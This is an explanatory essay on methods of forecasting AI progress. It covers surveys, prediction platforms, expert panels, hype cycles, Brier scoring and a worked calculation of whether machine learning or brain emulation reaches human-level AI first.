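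The 2023 survey also contains forecasts that anyone can check fairly soon. The respondents gave at least a 50 percent chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment website from scratch, write a song that listeners can't tell from a popular musician's new work, and download and fine-tune a language model by itself. Readers can use the results to judge how much to trust the same respondents on human-level AI.

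### Predicting research topics from papers

Mario Krenn and colleagues (2023) tried to predict what AI researchers would work on from what they had already published, rather than by asking them. They built a network of more than 64,000 concepts from the titles and abstracts of more than 143,000 AI papers, linking two concepts if a paper mentioned both. The task was to predict from the network at one date which unlinked pairs would be linked a few years later.

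Suppose no paper has yet mentioned both "spiking network" and "code generation". A program can estimate how likely a future paper is to do so by counting how many other concepts have appeared with each term, how many of those the two share, and how fast each is gaining new links. Krenn and colleagues compared ten forecasting methods. The best ones used measures that people had carefully chosen, and they did better than methods that learned everything from the network itself, which is a small exception to Sutton's bitter lesson.

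A program can rank pairs of concepts well even if most of its suggestions are wrong. Suppose 1,000 of a million unlinked pairs will gain a link, and the program flags 90 percent of these and only 5 percent of the rest. It flags 900 pairs correctly and 49,950 wrongly, so fewer than 2 percent of the pairs it suggests gain a link. With 64,000 concepts, there are about two billion pairs to choose from.

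This method is suited to finding neglected combinations of ideas and forecasting next year's conference topics. It is much less useful for deciding between machine learning and brain emulation, because a new link means only that somebody wrote about two ideas together, whether or not the combination worked. The network also came from AI papers, so it contains little of the work on microscopes and brain tissue that emulation depends on.

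### Hype cycles, road maps and money

Companies usually want to know when to buy a technology, and Gartner, a research and advisory firm, offers to forecast this. Since 1995 it has placed technologies on a curve it calls the hype cycle. On this curve, expectations rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb slowly to a plateau, where the technology is in productive use. Gartner also estimates how many years each technology will take to reach the plateau. In August 2023 it put generative AI at the peak and expected it to bring "transformational benefit" within two to five years.

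That forecast has a deadline but no clear criteria for judging whether it came true. A software company whose programmers now direct AI agents may feel it already has the benefit, while a hospital that uses a chatbot to write letters may not. Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer complained in 2010 that the curve also mixes people's expectations with the maturity of the technology.

In 2016, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly hype cycle charts and counted more than 200 technologies. Only a handful had moved along the curve roughly as the hype cycle predicts, and more than 50 had appeared in only one year. Gartner's readers rarely notice this, because each new chart leaves out what became of earlier technologies. The hype cycle is a poor way to tell which excitement will last, though it is a reasonable reminder that excitement comes before usefulness.

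A company's road map is part forecast and part plan. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would have an automated research intern by September 2026, and it announced one that month. The forecast succeeded in a sense, but OpenAI set the target, did the work and judged the result by its own measurements. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI systems in "late 2026 or early 2027", a period that has now begun. Both companies were trying to attract customers, investors and staff, which gave them a reason to name early dates, but they also knew more about their unreleased models than any outsider.

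Sarma and colleagues note that the biggest investors also make some of the boldest claims, so spending and forecasts are not independent evidence, even if investment looks more reliable than a road map. Companies may also invest because they fear falling behind. Suppose a company sees only a 10 percent chance that its rivals will build human-level AI soon, but expects to lose $2 trillion if they do. It could reasonably spend up to $200 billion to prevent that loss, even though it thinks human-level AI probably won't arrive soon.

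Low investment in emulation is just as hard to interpret. If investors demand a return of 15 percent a year, a guaranteed payment of $1 trillion in 2060 is worth only about $9 billion to them in 2026. Private investors would therefore largely ignore emulation even if everyone knew it would succeed in 2060. Spending on data centres is good evidence of what companies expect to sell over the next few years, but weak evidence about the 2050s.

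### Crowds and panels

Anyone can forecast on platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, which combine the answers into one probability and reward accuracy with points or money. The combined forecasts have a good record on short-term, well-defined questions, and they can change within hours of a new result, whereas surveys take months. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

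Metaculus and the surveys differ partly because their targets differ. A platform needs conditions that somebody can check, such as passing a list of tests, and these tend to be easier to meet than "every possible task". Market prices can also understate the probability of distant events. If a savings account pays 5 percent a year, a contract that pays $1 in 2040 if human-level AI exists by then is worth at most 51 cents in 2026. Even a trader who is certain of winning should pay no more than that, so a reader who took the price as a probability would wrongly conclude that traders thought the odds were about even.

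The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts from both experts and superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well on earlier forecasting questions. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave 2.3 percent and the AI experts 8.6 percent. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard.

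Forecasters had made a similar mistake before. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores AI models would reach on several tests by the end of June 2022. They expected 12.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the best model reached 50.3 percent. On MMLU they expected 57.1 percent, but the model Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent.

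Since 2025 the institute has also run a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and the general public. The experts disagree widely, for example about whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less.

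Some of the panel's questions have no measurable outcome, so members predict what the panel itself will say later. For one question about 2030, the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to say that the world most closely resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The institute at first reported this figure as an ordinary probability. It changed the wording after critics objected, according to *Introducing LEAP*.

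The critics were right that the chance of rapid progress is different from the share of the panel that will call progress rapid. One expert may think rapid progress has a 23 percent chance, and that everyone will recognise it if it happens. Another may be certain that the outcome will be somewhere in the middle, and confusing enough that 23 percent of the panel will call it rapid. Both would answer "23 percent", although the first thinks rapid progress is quite possible and the second doesn't expect it.

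Other questions have much clearer criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used tests by METR, which measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. On 20 April 2026, the best model had an 80 percent chance of completing 1.5-hour tasks. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. METR published a result for a new Anthropic model on 8 May, when the survey was nearly over, so early and late respondents had different evidence. The question stays open until the end of December.

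The panel also forecast when the figure would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Sarma and colleagues give a long-run doubling time of about seven months for a similar METR measure, at a 50 percent success rate. If the 80 percent figure grew as fast, the 2.4 doublings from 1.5 to 8 hours would take 17 months, until September 2027. So the experts must either have expected the trend to slow or not have extended it.

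### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score. For one question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Suppose Anna gives an event a 90 percent chance and Ben gives it 40 percent:

| | Anna (90%) | Ben (40%) |
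|---|---|---|
| The event happens | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| It doesn't happen | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |

The score rewards honesty. If the true chance of the event is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so a forecaster does best by saying q, which makes the other term zero. If the true chance is 40 percent, Ben can expect a score of 0.24 and Anna 0.49.

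It takes a long record to show Ben's skill, because Anna could easily look better on a single question. If the true chance of an event is 40 percent, it may well happen, and when it does, she beats Ben by a wide margin. Over twenty separate questions of this kind, she would have the better average only if at least 14 of the events happened, which has a probability of less than 1 percent.

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts scored 0.84, while an uninformed forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. Both groups' scores look very poor, but a single miss could be bad luck, since events with a true chance of 2.3 percent happen about once in 43 cases. The earlier misses on MATH and MMLU make bad luck a less convincing explanation, although these questions are not fully independent. A single improvement in training can raise scores on many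 mathematics tests at once, so ten correct forecasts about language models may amount to only two or three independent successes.

### What RAND's review concludes

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can check calibration on the arrival of human-level AI, because it hasn't happened yet and can happen for the first time only once. Forecasters who predict next year's AI test scores well may do badly on questions about 2050. Superforecasters are more skilled at forecasting than AI researchers but know less about the subject, and there is no track record for deciding whose opinion should count for more.

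Even forecasts of particular abilities are hard to check against a trend, because abilities can improve suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, for example, that models abruptly became better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

The RAND review also raises concerns about whether tests are independent of the companies whose models they measure. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned of OpenAI's involvement only on the day it announced its o3 model's result. Meta entered a public ranking with a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed substantially from the one people could download. Forecasters use such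 scores to decide whose predictions were right, so a company that can influence a test can also influence forecasters' track records.

Where people work may affect their expectations too. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see unreleased results, but they also tend to own shares and have chosen to join a company that expects such growth. Academics have less money at stake in AI's success, but many of them can't test ideas at full scale. The interviews don't show whether knowledge or incentives explain the difference, and 25 people are too few to represent either group.

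Sarma and colleagues rate the shift towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal because surveys, crowd platforms and computing models all show it. They say the rating concerns consistency and independence, not accuracy. But forecasters read one another's work and react to the same product launches, and Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that shared social networks can lead to shared errors. The agreement between the three methods is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent.

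Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth in the number of transistors on a chip became a schedule for the whole industry, because any company that fell behind it expected to lose customers. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts could affect the choice between machine learning and brain emulation in a similar way. If funders believe that emulation will come too late to matter, they won't pay for microscopes and neuroscientists, which will delay it further. Emulation, a field of fewer than 500 people, is much more vulnerable to this than machine learning.

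RAND's review has an unusual independence problem of its own, because it assesses forecasts by and about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and language models from those companies drafted most of its text. The human researchers checked the drafts and found wrong dates, misattributed quotations and citations of papers that did not exist. They saw no sign that the errors favoured one side.

The review was checked but still contains one old error. It repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts are indistinguishable from non-experts, ten years after Grace published the correction. A human author could easily have made the same mistake, since the original paper is much better known than the correction. The review's arguments about calibration and independence don't depend on this finding, and readers can judge them without trusting whoever wrote them.

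### From two timelines to an order of arrival

Most of these forecasts give a date for AI in general, whereas a funder who has to choose between machine learning and emulation needs to know which is likely to come first. It is possible to estimate this from two separate timelines. Suppose a forecaster gives these odds for human-level AI by each route:

| | Before 2040 | 2040 to 2060 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
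| Learning from data | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Emulation | 5% | 25% | 70% |

The numbers are only illustrative, though the 5 percent for emulation before 2040 is close to the 2.4 percent in Sandberg's model. "Later" includes never. If the two timelines are independent, the chance of any combination is the product of its two parts. Learning before 2040 with emulation between 2040 and 2060, for example, has a chance of 0.50 × 0.25 = 12.5 percent. The full set is:

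| | Emulation before 2040 | Emulation 2040 to 2060 | Emulation later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning before 2040 | 2.5% (same period) | 12.5% (learning first) | 35% (learning first) |
| Learning 2040 to 2060 | 1.5% (emulation first) | 7.5% (same period) | 21% (learning first) |
| Learning later | 1% (emulation first) | 5% (emulation first) | 14% (same period) |

Learning comes first in 12.5 + 35 + 21 = 68.5 percent of cases and emulation in 1.5 + 1 + 5 = 7.5 percent. In the remaining 24 percent, both arrive in the same period, and the odds don't show which is earlier. Even if emulation came first in all of those, its total would be only 31.5 percent.

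Emulation's 5 percent chance of early success therefore adds less than 5 percentage points to its chance of coming first, because in half of those cases machine learning also succeeds before 2040. Most of emulation's chance of coming first depends on machine learning succeeding very late.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the two dates are independent. Some causes would move both in the same direction. Cheaper chips help people who train models and people who simulate neurons, and a war or a long recession could delay both groups. Early success with learning would probably bring emulation forward too, though usually not enough for it to arrive first. Discoveries about how the brain learns could also help both approaches, as Byrnes expects.

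Suppose such causes were so strong that learning and emulation always arrived earliest in the same futures. Emulation would then arrive before 2040 only if learning did too, and it would never arrive in an earlier period than learning. Learning would arrive in an earlier period in 75 percent of cases, and both would arrive in the same period in the other 25 percent.

Other causes would move the dates in opposite directions. If learning stalled, money and talented people might move to emulation, which is part of why Koene supports it as a hedge. If learning succeeded, funders might lose interest in copying brains. Suppose these causes were so strong that the earlier one approach arrived, the later the other did. Emulation would then come first in 20 percent of cases and learning in 70 percent, and both would arrive in the same period in the remaining 10 percent.

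The forecaster's odds for each approach are the same in all three calculations, but emulation's chance of coming first ranges from zero to one in five. Surveying forecasters about each date separately can't show which calculation is closest to the truth. It would be better to ask them how likely emulation is between 2040 and 2060 if nobody has reached human-level AI through learning by 2040. If the two timelines are independent, that condition leaves the probability at 25 percent. A forecaster who would raise or lower it should not multiply the probabilities from the two timelines.
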